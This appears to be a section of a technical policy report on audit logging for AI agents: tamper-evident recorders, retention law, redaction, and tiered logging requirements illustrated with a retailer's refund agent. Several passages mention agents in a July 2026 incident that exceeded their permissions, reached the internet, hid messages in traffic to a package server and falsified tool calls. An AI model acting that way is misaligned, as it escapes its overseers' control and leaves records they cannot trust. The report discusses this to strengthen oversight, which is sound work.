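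### What tamper evidence costs

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured the overhead of a system that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public witness. They added one layer at a time and recorded 10,000 artificial events in each of 30 runs. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second.

| Setup | Median time per event | 99% of events take at most | Storage per event |
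|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured entries with a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 bytes |
| Plus a Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 4,068 µs | 512 bytes |
| Plus a signed message for the public witness | 47.6 µs | 30,021 µs | 512 bytes |

The paper states that the full system adds about 48 microseconds per event, but this is the total recording time. The plain log takes 20 microseconds, so the protection adds about 27. The payment service took 0.89 seconds to answer the grinder refund, more than 30,000 times the time added by the protection. Every hundredth event takes longer because the recorder builds the tree and signs the message, which it could do in the background. On 38 events from real coding agents, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

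The researchers also edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in the log. The chain alone caught 90 per cent of the edits and deletions. It missed those that affected the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. With the Merkle tree, the system caught them all. The researchers evidently did not recompute the later hashes, since a rebuilt chain would have passed. In a separate test, they recorded a second, internally consistent version of the log, and only the full system with its public witness detected it.

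Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system doesn't guarantee completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log. Entries written after an intruder has taken full control can't be trusted. If someone loses the stored content, the hashes prove that a log existed but can't restore it. An operator can also delay sending hashes to the witness, so somebody has to watch for late ones. The researchers suggest that special hardware could one day prove to outsiders that an unmodified recorder is running, but they haven't built this.

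### Does the witness need to be a blockchain?

The system uses a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together, as a public record for checking the log. After every 100 events, the recorder publishes a 32-byte hash and a link to the previous hash. The researchers estimate that 100,000 events would cost 6,885 dollars on the main Ethereum network, but only 2.30 dollars on a cheaper network built on top of it. Both figures depend on fees and exchange rates that change constantly.

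If the refund agent produced 20,000 entries a day, the cheaper network would cost about 46 cents a day at those rates. If the entries were spread evenly, 100 would accumulate in about seven minutes, and changes made during that time could go undetected. On a quiet night, that window could last for hours, so the retailer should also publish a hash after a fixed time, however few entries there are.

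Simpler witnesses include a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with its time of receipt, and a transparency log, which adds the hash to a public Merkle tree. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes blockchain records for agents, builds on both. Dai and colleagues used a public timestamping service for their second recorder.

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage with a hash chain is enough for internal audits. Where two parties have agreed on an auditor, they say a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. They see a case for a blockchain when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral witness. Even then, the parties need to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder and have access to the log's content, which isn't on the blockchain. The researchers didn't test the alternatives, so they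 base the advantage they claim on an analysis of whom each party has to trust.

The retailer probably doesn't need a blockchain, because it can name a timestamping authority in its contracts with the software company and the payment service. The case for a blockchain would be stronger in a dispute with a foreign courier whose agent the retailer had never dealt with. For the retailer's own refunds, regularly comparing its log with the payment service's ledger would be more useful than a better witness, because the comparison can reveal a payment that the agent never logged.

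## How much is kept, for how long, and who may read it?

An auditor can compare the agent's log with the payment service's ledger only while both records exist. But the log also contains customers' emails, staff members' decisions and sometimes passwords. For most text-based agents, these contents are a stronger reason not to keep everything forever than the storage space it would need.

### How large the log gets

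Most of the volume comes from the contexts that the harness sends to the model. Take a run of 50 steps that starts with a context of 10,000 tokens. If each step adds 2,000 tokens of tool results and model output, the last context has 108,000. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes. For n steps, a first context of c tokens and d tokens added per step, the harness needs this much space:

`whole contexts = 4 × [n × c + d × n × (n − 1) / 2] bytes`

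`additions only = 4 × [c + d × (n − 1)] bytes`

In the example, the whole contexts total 2,950,000 tokens, while the first context and the later additions total 108,000. The last two columns assume 10,000 such runs a day and 183 days in six months.

| What the harness stores | One run | One day | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every context in full | 11.8 MB | 118 GB | 21.6 TB |
| The first context and later additions | 0.43 MB | 4.3 GB | 0.79 TB |

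Longer runs widen the gap. At 100 steps, storing the full context at each step takes 43.6 MB, while storing only what each step adds takes 0.83 MB. Even so, 21.6 terabytes is less than a third of what one US agency expected to collect every day under the 2021 federal logging rules.

Storing only additions works if each context repeats the previous one. When the harness shortens or reorders the context, it must log that change too. Losing one addition damages the record of every later context in the run. Screenshots, which ISO/IEC's 2025 draft mentions as a possible kind of log entry, would add 25 MB to the run at one 500-kilobyte image per step.

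### What a sample can miss

The retailer could also save space by keeping only some runs. If it keeps a random share s of all runs, and k runs went wrong, the chance that it has at least one of the bad ones is:

`P = 1 − (1 − s)^k`

Each bad run has a 1 − s chance of being left out of the sample, and multiplying these chances gives the probability that all of them are left out. With a 10 per cent sample and five bad runs, that probability is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 0.59, so the retailer has a 41 per cent chance of keeping at least one. Its chance of keeping all five is 1 in 100,000. To be 95 per cent sure of keeping at least one, it would need to keep 45 per cent of its runs.

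Samples work well for common behaviour. If the retailer keeps a tenth of its 10,000 daily runs, it has enough to estimate that the agent omits its refund note in 3 per cent of cases, give or take one percentage point. If the agent had wrongly refunded 200 customers who mentioned a lawyer, the sample would contain about 20 of them. But if a customer disputes her own refund, there is only a 10 per cent chance that the retailer kept the record of her run.

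Harnesses should therefore never sample events where a single case matters:

- payments and other actions that change something outside the agent;
- approvals, refusals and timeouts;
- changes to permissions, limits, instructions or memory;
- handovers to other agents;
- the start and end of each run.

If the harness logged only a sample of payments, a refund that appeared only in the payment service's ledger might have fallen outside the sample, so the auditor could conclude nothing from its absence from the log. These entries are also small. The grinder run produced about 20 entries for three model calls, so a 50-step run might produce 330. At 512 bytes each, the entries from all runs would take up 0.31 terabytes over six months.

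Only the contexts are worth sampling, and the retailer should first remove the repetition from them. Storing just the additions for all runs takes 0.79 terabytes, while storing full contexts for a tenth of the runs takes 2.16 terabytes. If 0.79 terabytes is still too much, the retailer can keep everything for a few weeks, then keep only a random sample of the runs, plus every run with an error, refusal or complaint.

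### The six-month minimum

The AI Act sets a minimum retention period for the logs that Article 12 requires for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online copy of the Act. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override them.

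The wording of Article 26 seems to rule out sampling by deleting logs soon after they are written. The retailer has probably broken the article if its loan agent writes full contexts for every application and it deletes nine in ten after a month. If the agent writes full contexts for only one application in ten, the retailer has to keep those.

Six months may be too short for the loan agent. Borrowers might not start to miss payments until a year after the agent approved them. By then, a provider that had kept the logs for only six months could no longer check what information the scores were based on. It would have trouble defending six months as appropriate to the system's purpose.

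Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, and some of that law's retention periods are much longer. Under MiFID II, the EU's rules for investment firms, a firm must keep records of communications about clients' orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. An agent that took orders from clients would produce such records. Until 2026, US federal agencies had to keep most of their logs for 30 months.

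The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the AI Act sets no minimum retention period for its logs. Tax and accounting law may still require the retailer to keep payment records for years, but that gives it little reason to keep the emails as long.

### What model suppliers keep

Model suppliers often keep data for much less than six months. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives 30 days as the usual limit for inputs and outputs from its programming interface (API). Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for the API of its Claude models. Both companies make exceptions for legal requirements, and Anthropic also makes one for enforcing its usage policy.

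Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the supplier keeps none of their text. But Anthropic's *API and data retention* also describes a default retention period of six years for transcripts of agent sessions on users' own machines.

| Arrangement | What the supplier keeps |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms in 2025 | Inputs and outputs for 30 days |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | No inputs or outputs |
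| Anthropic API, standard terms in late 2025 | Inputs and outputs for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API with zero retention | No stored prompts or responses after the call |
| Cowork and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent apps, on users' machines | Transcripts for six years, unless the customer sets its own limit |
| The same company's cloud sessions | Transcripts, with no default limit |

A retailer can therefore find one default too short for an audit and another too long for privacy law, at the same supplier.

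In 2026, zero retention also limited which models a customer could use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers of its Bedrock service choose a mode in which it stores nothing and shares nothing with the model's developer. If a customer in this mode calls a model whose developer requires retention, Bedrock blocks the request. Anthropic had such a requirement for its most capable models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company backed away from it in September after business customers objected. Anthropic's replacement system will give those customers the protections of zero retention "eventually", so a customer should check the terms for the exact model it plans to use.

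A supplier can defeat the purpose of the six-month rule by deleting its copy of the logs, even if nobody breaks the rule. Suppose the loan agent rejects an application on 3 April 2028. The retailer must keep its logs until at least 3 October, but the AI company deletes its copy by 3 May. If the applicant complains in June and the retailer relied on the supplier to store the contexts, nobody can find out what the model received. The retailer could argue that those logs were never under its control, and the AI company could argue that it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan agent.

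The retailer can avoid this if its harness saves each input and output at the time of the call. But the supplier's deletion also removes an independent check. Dai and colleagues compared their second recorder with the supplier's own copies of the model calls. An auditor has about 30 days to make the same comparison, and can't make it at all under zero retention.

### Reasons to keep less

By contrast, Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Article 17 lets people ask an organisation to erase their data, with exceptions that include legal obligations under EU or national law and the defence of legal claims.

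The exceptions apply differently to the retailer's two agents. If a rejected applicant asks for erasure after two months, the retailer can cite the AI Act's minimum retention period for the loan agent's logs. No such minimum applies to the grinder email. The retailer could keep it while a dispute over the refund was still realistic, but possible future research on the agent would be a weak reason to keep every customer's email for years.

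ISO/IEC's draft requires the provider's technical documentation to include retention policies, where these apply. It doesn't set a retention period, and the retailer has to reconcile the two laws itself. The European Commission's text of Article 26 directs deployers of high-risk systems to use information from the provider when they carry out a data protection impact assessment.

Agent logs also record what the retailer's staff do. An entry for each approval shows which clerk answered, when and how quickly, and a manager could easily use this to rank employees. Before an employer uses a high-risk system at work, Article 26 requires it to inform the affected workers and their representatives. National law can go further, as in Germany, where works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An employer that introduced approval logs for audits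 and later used them to judge clerks' speed would need to justify the second purpose separately.

Some of the most dangerous data gets into the log by accident. A coding agent might open a configuration file that contains a database password. The harness adds the file to the context, and the logging software saves it. If this happens at step 5 of a 50-step run and the harness stores every context in full, the log will contain 45 copies of the password. An agent that searches a shared mailbox can collect private messages in the same way. Anyone who can read the log can read this data, even if they might not have had access to it in the original system.

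### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

A US copyright case shows how quickly a deletion policy can change. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers later brought their own cases. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, but OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within 30 days of a user's request, so the evidence was disappearing during the litigation.

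On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, and API traffic from ordinary business customers. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had nothing stored for them. A retailer on standard terms could no longer assume that its customers' emails would be deleted after 30 days.

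OpenAI argued that the order overrode its promises to users. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can show whether the remaining evidence is biased. District Judge Sidney Stein also refused to narrow the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete conversations because they may be infringing copyright. Any sample can be biased in this way. The formula for bad runs assumes that runs are missing at random, so it fails if bad runs are more likely to disappear.

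The order also created a conflict with European law. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so it doesn't cover a US court order. OpenAI could have tried the exception for legal claims, but it said only that it had to follow the law while it challenged the order.

The parties settled this part of the dispute in October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team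 can access the stored data.

The publishers had asked to see some of the logs before this settlement. On 5 January, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported that Judge Stein had upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

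In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI continued to delete conversations after the order of 13 May (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations in the sample, about 5 per cent, because it had deleted the originals. They also say that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations in a way that made them unsearchable, so a log can exist and still be of little use. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August, OpenAI told the court that it had not violated the order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

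### Redaction, encryption and deleted keys

Redaction means removing sensitive details from a log before storing or sharing it. It works best on data that no later reader will need, such as passwords and full card numbers. A tool can also remove too much. In OpenAI's first version of the 20 million conversations, AI software made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. According to News Plaintiffs, the judge called the result "unusable". They say that even the second version lacked some of the publishers' own names and web domains, which they wanted to search for.

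The retailer would have the same problem if it blanked out every name in the loan agent's log. Nobody could discover that the agent had looked up the wrong Anna Müller. Replacing each person's name with a number unique to that person would hide the names and still show the mix-up. Redaction software also misses things, and a password in an unusual format may stay in the log.

Encryption lets the retailer keep the full content and restrict who can read it. The refund agent's harness could handle the grinder email like this:

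1. The harness creates a random encryption key for customer 20817 and stores it on a separate machine.
2. It encrypts her email and the contexts with that key and puts them in a content store.
3. It writes the ordinary log entries, which contain the customer number, the amount, the outcome and a hash of the encrypted content. The hash chain covers these entries.
4. When the retailer no longer has a reason to keep the email, it deletes the key.

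After step 4, the encrypted email remains in the store and in every backup, but nobody can read it. The hash still matches, so the chain passes its check. If the email had been in the log itself, erasing it would have broken the chain.

Deleting the key doesn't erase copies that someone decrypted earlier, or a note on the customer in the agent's memory. Some contexts also contain several people's data, such as a customer's complaint about a named courier, and deleting a single key can't erase one person's data and keep the other's. The retailer also needs a way to suspend deletion, because an automatic job that deletes keys every night would permanently destroy any evidence a court had ordered the retailer to preserve.

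### Why hashing doesn't hide a refund

Hashing the content, as Sharif's log format does with a tool call's arguments, seems simpler but doesn't fully protect it. Although a hash function can't be run backwards, someone who has the hash can guess the original value, hash the guess and compare the results.

The details of a refund are easy to guess. If order numbers have five digits, there are 100,000 of them, and there are 20,000 possible amounts up to 200 euros, counted in cents. That makes 2 billion combinations, which a computer trying 10 million a second would get through in 200 seconds. Anyone who knew how the harness arranged the arguments could recover the order number and amount of every refund in the log. An email address is just as easy to guess if the attacker has a list of customers to test.

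The harness can prevent this by adding a long random value, called a salt, before it computes the hash:

`h = H(salt, arguments)`

An attacker who doesn't know a 128-bit salt must try up to about 3.4 × 10^38 salts to test each guess at the arguments. The harness must use a new salt for each entry and keep it with the encrypted content, away from the log. An auditor who receives the arguments and the salt can still check the entry. Until the retailer deletes both the salt and the arguments, it can link the hash to the customer, so the hash remains personal data for the retailer.

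An ordinary hash is enough for long random values, such as a 40-character access key, because nobody can guess them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing stolen credentials. Complete redaction would have made that comparison impossible, but if each company had logged hashes of the keys, they could have found the same match without storing the keys in readable form.

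### Who reads which part

ISO/IEC's draft requires organisations to take the purposes of different readers into account when they protect a log. For the retailer, the division could look like this:

| Reader | What they can see | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Contexts of faulty runs, with numbers in place of names | Access ends once the fault is fixed |
| Auditor | Payments, limits and approvals for every run in the period | No emails or contexts by default |
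| Incident investigator | Decrypted contexts | A second person approves each request |
| Customer | Records of the agent's actions on her own request | The retailer removes other people's data |
| Software company | Errors and tool calls without customers' details | The contract states the purpose and a deletion date |

The retailer should log every use of these permissions, since a curious employee with access to decrypted emails can do as much harm as an intruder. It also needs a quick way to widen an investigator's access. After the July attack, the outside investigators missed the falsified tool calls while they had only the transcripts OpenAI selected.

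These limits bind the retailer and the companies it has contracts with, but not a court. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not hand over its stored logs "at this time", but less than three months later it had lost its appeal over the 20 million conversations.

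## Can tiered logging requirements for learned systems be set in advance?

The retailer has to make most of its logging choices before the refund agent answers its first email, because the harness can't later record an event it missed. For a Linux server, the retailer could copy these choices from a published checklist. Standards bodies are still drafting the equivalent for learned systems, and some of their texts suggest that nobody can finish such a list before launch. Other texts treat an AI system as ordinary software. Each view is right about only some requirements.

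### The case against

According to the introduction to ISO/IEC's 2025 draft, "real-world needs often emerge only after deployment". For example, staff took three months to notice that the refund agent was giving undeserved refunds to customers who mentioned a lawyer.

An agent's behaviour can also change while all its settings stay the same, for example when the AI company updates the model without renaming it. The cause can also lie outside the system. According to VDE, an earlier draft of the European logging standard distinguishes changes in a system's data or performance from changes in its users or environment. If a consumer forum tells its readers that mentioning a lawyer gets a quick refund, a fault that used to cost the retailer 50 euros a week might now cost 500, with the same model, harness and instructions. Light logging would then no longer be the right choice for a retailer that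 chose it because the fault seemed cheap.

Agents can also combine permitted actions in ways nobody listed. A customer returns a 380-euro espresso machine, and the agent issues two refunds of 190 euros. Each is below the 200-euro limit, so the harness doesn't require approval for either. The retailer's list of events would include refunds and refusals, but probably not a refund split in two.

### The case for

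Even when its behaviour is surprising, the model only produces text. It needs the refund function to make a payment, the database to delete data, and a network connection to send a message to another company. Developers wrote this software and can make it log every call, whatever prompted the call. If each refund leaves four entries, as the grinder refund did, the split refund leaves eight.

Some companies already publish lists of this kind. GitLab runs a software development platform with features that use language models. Its *Logged events* gives each event's name, severity level and arguments, and the part of the system that logs it. One event is the refusal of an action that the user isn't permitted to perform. GitLab's developers could specify that entry without knowing how the model behaves.

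The NIST staff adapting the US control catalogue to AI take a similar view. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) expect the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any type of software.

An organisation can also decide in advance what a system must be able to log, and leave open what it logs at a given moment. In an example from NIST's guidance on AU-2, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, a system may need the ability to log every file access, but the organisation may switch this on only in specific circumstances because it slows the system down. The retailer could likewise build full context logging into the harness and write a rule before launch that applies it to a tenth of runs, then to all of them when refunds rise above a set level. ISO/IEC calls logging that starts when a threshold or rule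 is met "conditional".

### Testing each case against the other

The split refund is less of a problem for setting logging requirements in advance than it seems, because each refund was logged. Even though nobody had thought of splitting, an auditor can later write a query that adds up the refunds for each order and find the 380 euros.

The lawyer problem is harder because the evidence is in the emails and contexts. The retailer can decide to keep all of these without foreseeing the problem, but the retention period limits how late it can notice a problem and still have the evidence. If the undeserved refunds were spread evenly over three months and the retailer deletes contexts after 30 days, the contexts for about two-thirds of the cases will be gone when staff start looking.

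Logging requirements are hardest to set in advance when one tool can do almost anything. If the refund agent gets a tool that runs code, a single entry reading "script run" may cover the deletion of 500 customer records. The retailer would then need a recorder that covers programs, files and network connections, like the one Dai and colleagues built for coding agents. Even a complete record may be hard to interpret. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged messages through a server meant for software packages, so a list of network connections would have shown traffic to a permitted server.

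A list of channels also has to stay complete. Server checklists depend on an inventory too, but some agents can install their own skills or software during a run, which servers don't normally do.

The useful distinction is therefore between requirements that ordinary software can meet whatever the model does, and requirements that depend on how the model behaves. The retailer can treat them in three ways:

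- **Fixed:** the requirement is the same before and after launch, such as an entry for every payment.
- **Parameter:** the requirement contains a value that somebody must choose and may later revise, such as how long to keep contexts.
- **Triggered:** the requirement starts when something specific happens, such as the arrival of a new tool.

None of these covers a change that nobody foresaw and no component detects. To catch such a change, the retailer still relies on people reading some of the logs and on customer complaints.

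### What should a tier depend on?

Tiers are useful only if the retailer can tell which one applies. The four possible bases for assigning a tier differ in how far they let the retailer work this out before launch.

| Basis | What the retailer can check before launch | How the tier can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility of harm | The worst likely result of each action, and whether anyone can undo it | Nobody thought of the harm |
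| Authority granted | The agent's tools, accounts and limits | The agent finds a way to do more than it may |
| Autonomy | Which actions wait for a person | Staff approve requests without reading them |
| Measured capability | Test results for the exact model version | The tests miss an ability, or the supplier changes the model |

Authority is the easiest to check, since a script can read the list of tools and the refund limit. It also changes at a definite moment, when someone grants a new permission. But it only describes what an agent is allowed to do, and the agents in the July attack went far beyond what they were allowed. They were supposed to have no contact with the internet, so a tier based only on authority would have placed them near the bottom.

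A tier based on capability would have placed them higher, because OpenAI was testing their ability to break into software. A retailer can hardly run such tests itself, so it would have to rely on the AI company's results. A low score also doesn't justify logging less, because a model that can't break into software can still send 200 euros to the wrong person.

An agent's autonomy is easy to misjudge. An agent that needs approval for every refund has more autonomy than its settings suggest if one clerk approves 300 requests an hour. The retailer can only discover this from the approval entries, so it needs some logging before it can choose the right tier.

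For the refund agent, authority and reversibility are the most practical basis for setting the logging tier. The retailer can read the agent's authority from its settings and judge reversibility for each tool. Measured capability can raise the tier but shouldn't lower it.

### The traceability levels in CEN's draft

Under CEN's draft standard for the AI Act, the provider first determines how much traceability suits the system's intended purpose. It then uses a table headed "Traceability levels" to find which additional logging requirements apply, based on the characteristics of the hazardous situations it has identified.

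The first question in the table is whether any associated harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. For example, if the loan agent refuses a family, somebody else could buy the house they wanted, and no later correction would get it back. If two years pass before anyone compares enough refusals to discover discrimination, the provider has to keep the logs for two years.

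Nobody can know that period exactly at launch, but the provider could estimate it from how long earlier complaints took to surface and revise the estimate later. The AI Act's retention rule also combines a fixed minimum of six months with a parameter, the longer period that suits the system's purpose.

The table applies only to hazardous situations the provider has identified, which is a weakness for learned systems. CEN notes in its definitions that providers don't necessarily identify a system's risks before putting it on the market. If the provider never considered foreign payslips, the loan agent gets no additional requirement for them. Two providers may also disagree about a risk they have both identified. CEN's *AI Risk Management*, the companion draft that the logging standard relies on, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable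 levels.

This makes the clause on "continual reassessment of events to log" important. CEN placed it among the requirements for identifying events, next to the provider's original choice of events. It takes up less than a page, according to CEN's table of contents. The draft's definition of an event includes those that come to light through monitoring after sale and user feedback, so a complaint about a foreign payslip could prompt a reassessment and lead to a new logging criterion.

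A useful reassessment plan would name the person responsible, the longest interval between reviews and the changes that trigger an early review. An auditor could do little with a promise to reassess the list "regularly". The provider can set all three before launch, even though it can't yet list the new events. The plan should also require the provider to keep every old version of the list. Otherwise, an investigator who finds no entries about foreign payslips in March can't tell whether there were no such payslips or whether the provider only started logging them in April.

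### How far NIST's overlays have come

In the United States, NIST is adapting its existing controls to AI through overlays. It published a concept paper for the project, then called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025. It renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

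Two of the five planned use cases in NIST's COSAiS project concern agents. *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an agent system as one that makes decisions and takes action with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. In the multi-agent case, several agents coordinate their actions. Neither description mentions logging.

In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline for the first overlay, which covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. The first two volumes were due as public drafts by the end of June 2026. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed neither draft when NIST updated it in October, and still described both agent use cases as proposed. The agent overlay comes last in the planned order, and NIST aims to finalise the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

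The project has published very little about logging so far. NIST's outline lists AU-2, on choosing event types, and AU-6, on reviewing the logs, as candidates for the predictive overlay, but doesn't adapt either to AI. Its planned format has room for recommended values, so a later draft could fill in AU-2's blank with a list of events for agents. Organisations could still ignore the list, because NIST doesn't require anyone to use the overlays.

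The outline is more informative about how NIST might handle change. One control, on vulnerability scanning, normally leaves the frequency blank. NIST proposes to fill it in by requiring scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or the pipeline around it, and at intervals the organisation chooses according to risk. This combines a fixed requirement, a trigger and a parameter, and the same wording would work for testing logs.

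However, NIST warns in the same outline that minor configuration changes could greatly alter a predictive model's behaviour. An organisation that scans only after changes it considers "significant" could miss these. A logging requirement would be easier to check if any new model version triggered it, and the organisation could then choose a shorter test for small updates.

So far, the overlays also don't vary with risk. NIST assumes that every system has a moderate impact rating and already meets the moderate baseline, though it intends to revisit this assumption after receiving comments. If the assumption stays, an agent that sorts emails and an agent that pays out loans would start from the same controls, and each organisation would have to work out how the controls should differ.

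### A precedent from medical devices

Medical device regulators have dealt with planned changes to learned systems for longer. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to submit a significant device change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the changed version. Manufacturers that retrain their software on new data could therefore have to make repeated submissions. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

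The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides such a plan into three parts. The table gives two invented examples. The first is for software that looks for strokes in brain scans, and the second applies the same structure to the refund agent's logs.

| Part of the plan | Stroke software | Refund agent's logging |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the planned changes | Retrain on images from two new types of scanner | Move to the supplier's next model; add a tool that issues vouchers |
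| Protocol for making and testing them | Release only if the software finds at least 95 per cent of strokes in a fixed test set | Release only if all planted events reach the log and few enough notes are missing |
| Impact assessment | Better results on new scanners, possibly more false alarms on old ones | The log will hold more personal data; a customer could receive both a voucher and a refund |

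The manufacturer commits to what it will change and which results it will accept, without having to predict what the retrained software will do. If a change falls outside the plan or fails the test, the manufacturer generally has to go back to the FDA or leave the device as it was. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. In the retailer's case, a plan for model updates would not cover letting the refund agent approve loans.

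The AI Act leaves room for something similar, because a change that the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification. A provider that describes its model updates and their tests in that assessment could avoid a new assessment for each update. The plan would have to include logging, since the provider would use the log to show which version ran and whether it passed its tests.

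The comparison has limits. A device manufacturer decides when to retrain its software, whereas the retailer may find out late, or never, that the AI company has changed the model it rents. The manufacturer can also measure the stroke software's success against scans that doctors have already labelled, but there is no equivalent set of correct answers for whether a log contains what a future investigator will need. The FDA examines the manufacturer's plan before the plan takes effect, while nobody outside the retailer would have to examine the refund agent's plan.

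### An illustrative profile for the refund agent

The three-tier profile below is an illustration written for this report, not taken from any standard or agency. Its numbers are judgements, and another retailer could reasonably choose different ones. The refund agent gets the highest tier whose condition it meets.

| Tier | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads data and drafts replies, and staff carry out every action | A clerk issues each refund |
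| 2 | The agent acts on its own within a limit, and the retailer can normally reverse the action | Refunds up to 200 euros |
| 3 | The agent can take irreversible actions, pay more than 200 euros without approval, run code or instruct another company's agent | Deleting customer records |

The agent that handled the grinder refund is in Tier 2. It would move to Tier 3 if the retailer let it delete records or send damage claims to the courier's agent. Each tier includes the requirements of the tiers below it.

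| From tier | Requirement | Kind | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness logs the start and end of every run, and every tool call that the model proposes, the harness refuses or a tool carries out | Fixed | Plant 300 events and look for each one in the log |
| 1 | No tool can change the log | Fixed | Try to alter an entry through each tool; every attempt must fail |
| 1 | The retailer keeps contexts for 30 days in Tier 1, 6 months in Tier 2 and 12 months in Tier 3 | Parameter | Rebuild the oldest context that should still exist and compare its hash |
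| 1 | The harness blocks a new tool until planted calls to it appear in the log | Triggered by a new tool | Register a dummy tool; the harness must refuse to call it |
| 1 | After a serious complaint or an unexplained pattern, the retailer suspends deletion within an hour | Triggered by an incident | Hold a drill and check that the nightly deletion job leaves the data alone |
| 2 | The harness logs a payment before it sends the request and again after the answer | Fixed | Stop a test harness between the two; the first entry must survive |
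| 2 | The agent's note on its reason is missing from less than 5 per cent of refunds, or 1 per cent in Tier 3 | Parameter | Run 1,000 test emails and calculate the highest plausible rate |
| 2 | The retailer compares the log with the payment service's ledger every week, or every day in Tier 3 | Parameter | Remove one payment from a copy of the log; the comparison must find it |
| 2 | The retailer repeats the note test within a day and has staff read 100 random runs within a week | Triggered by a new model or edited instructions | Change the version in a test copy; an alert must follow if nobody runs the test |
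| 2 | The harness logs the old and new text of every note and saves a weekly snapshot | Triggered by switching memory on | Rebuild last Tuesday's memory and compare it with a backup |
| 3 | A separate recorder logs programs, files and network connections | Fixed | Run a script with known actions and look for each one |
| 3 | An outside witness stores the latest hash every five minutes | Parameter | Rewrite an entry in a copy of the log; the check must fail |

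The six-month retention period for Tier 2 is based on the lawyer problem, which staff took three months to notice. Six months leaves time to investigate. The retailer would have to justify keeping customers' emails that long under data protection law. If its staff usually spotted problems within four weeks, it should choose a shorter period.

The note requirement depends on the model, so its test needs a tolerance. In the retailer's earlier trial, the note was missing in 30 of 1,000 cases, or 3 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), so the agent passes in Tier 2 and fails in Tier 3. To meet the stricter limit, the retailer could make the harness reject any refund call without a note. The requirement would then become fixed, because ordinary software would guarantee that a note exists, although the note could still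 give a false reason.

Suppose the retailer decides in March to let the agent delete old customer records. Adding the new tool triggers the planted calls, and the harness blocks the tool until those calls appear in the log. Because deletion is irreversible, the agent also moves to Tier 3, so the retailer has to set up the second recorder, find a witness and solve the problem of the missing notes. It may well decide to have a clerk keep deleting the records.

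A silent change of model is harder to handle, because the trigger works only if something detects the change. If the supplier returns token probabilities, the retailer can use the cheap hourly test that Chauvin and colleagues developed. Otherwise, it would have to repeat the note test on a schedule, say once a month, and accept that a change could go unnoticed for up to a month.

A model's measured capability could also trigger more logging. If the AI company reports that its new model can break into software without help, the retailer could add the second recorder in Tier 2 as well, at least until someone has checked which connections the agent's server allows.

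### How planted events test a log

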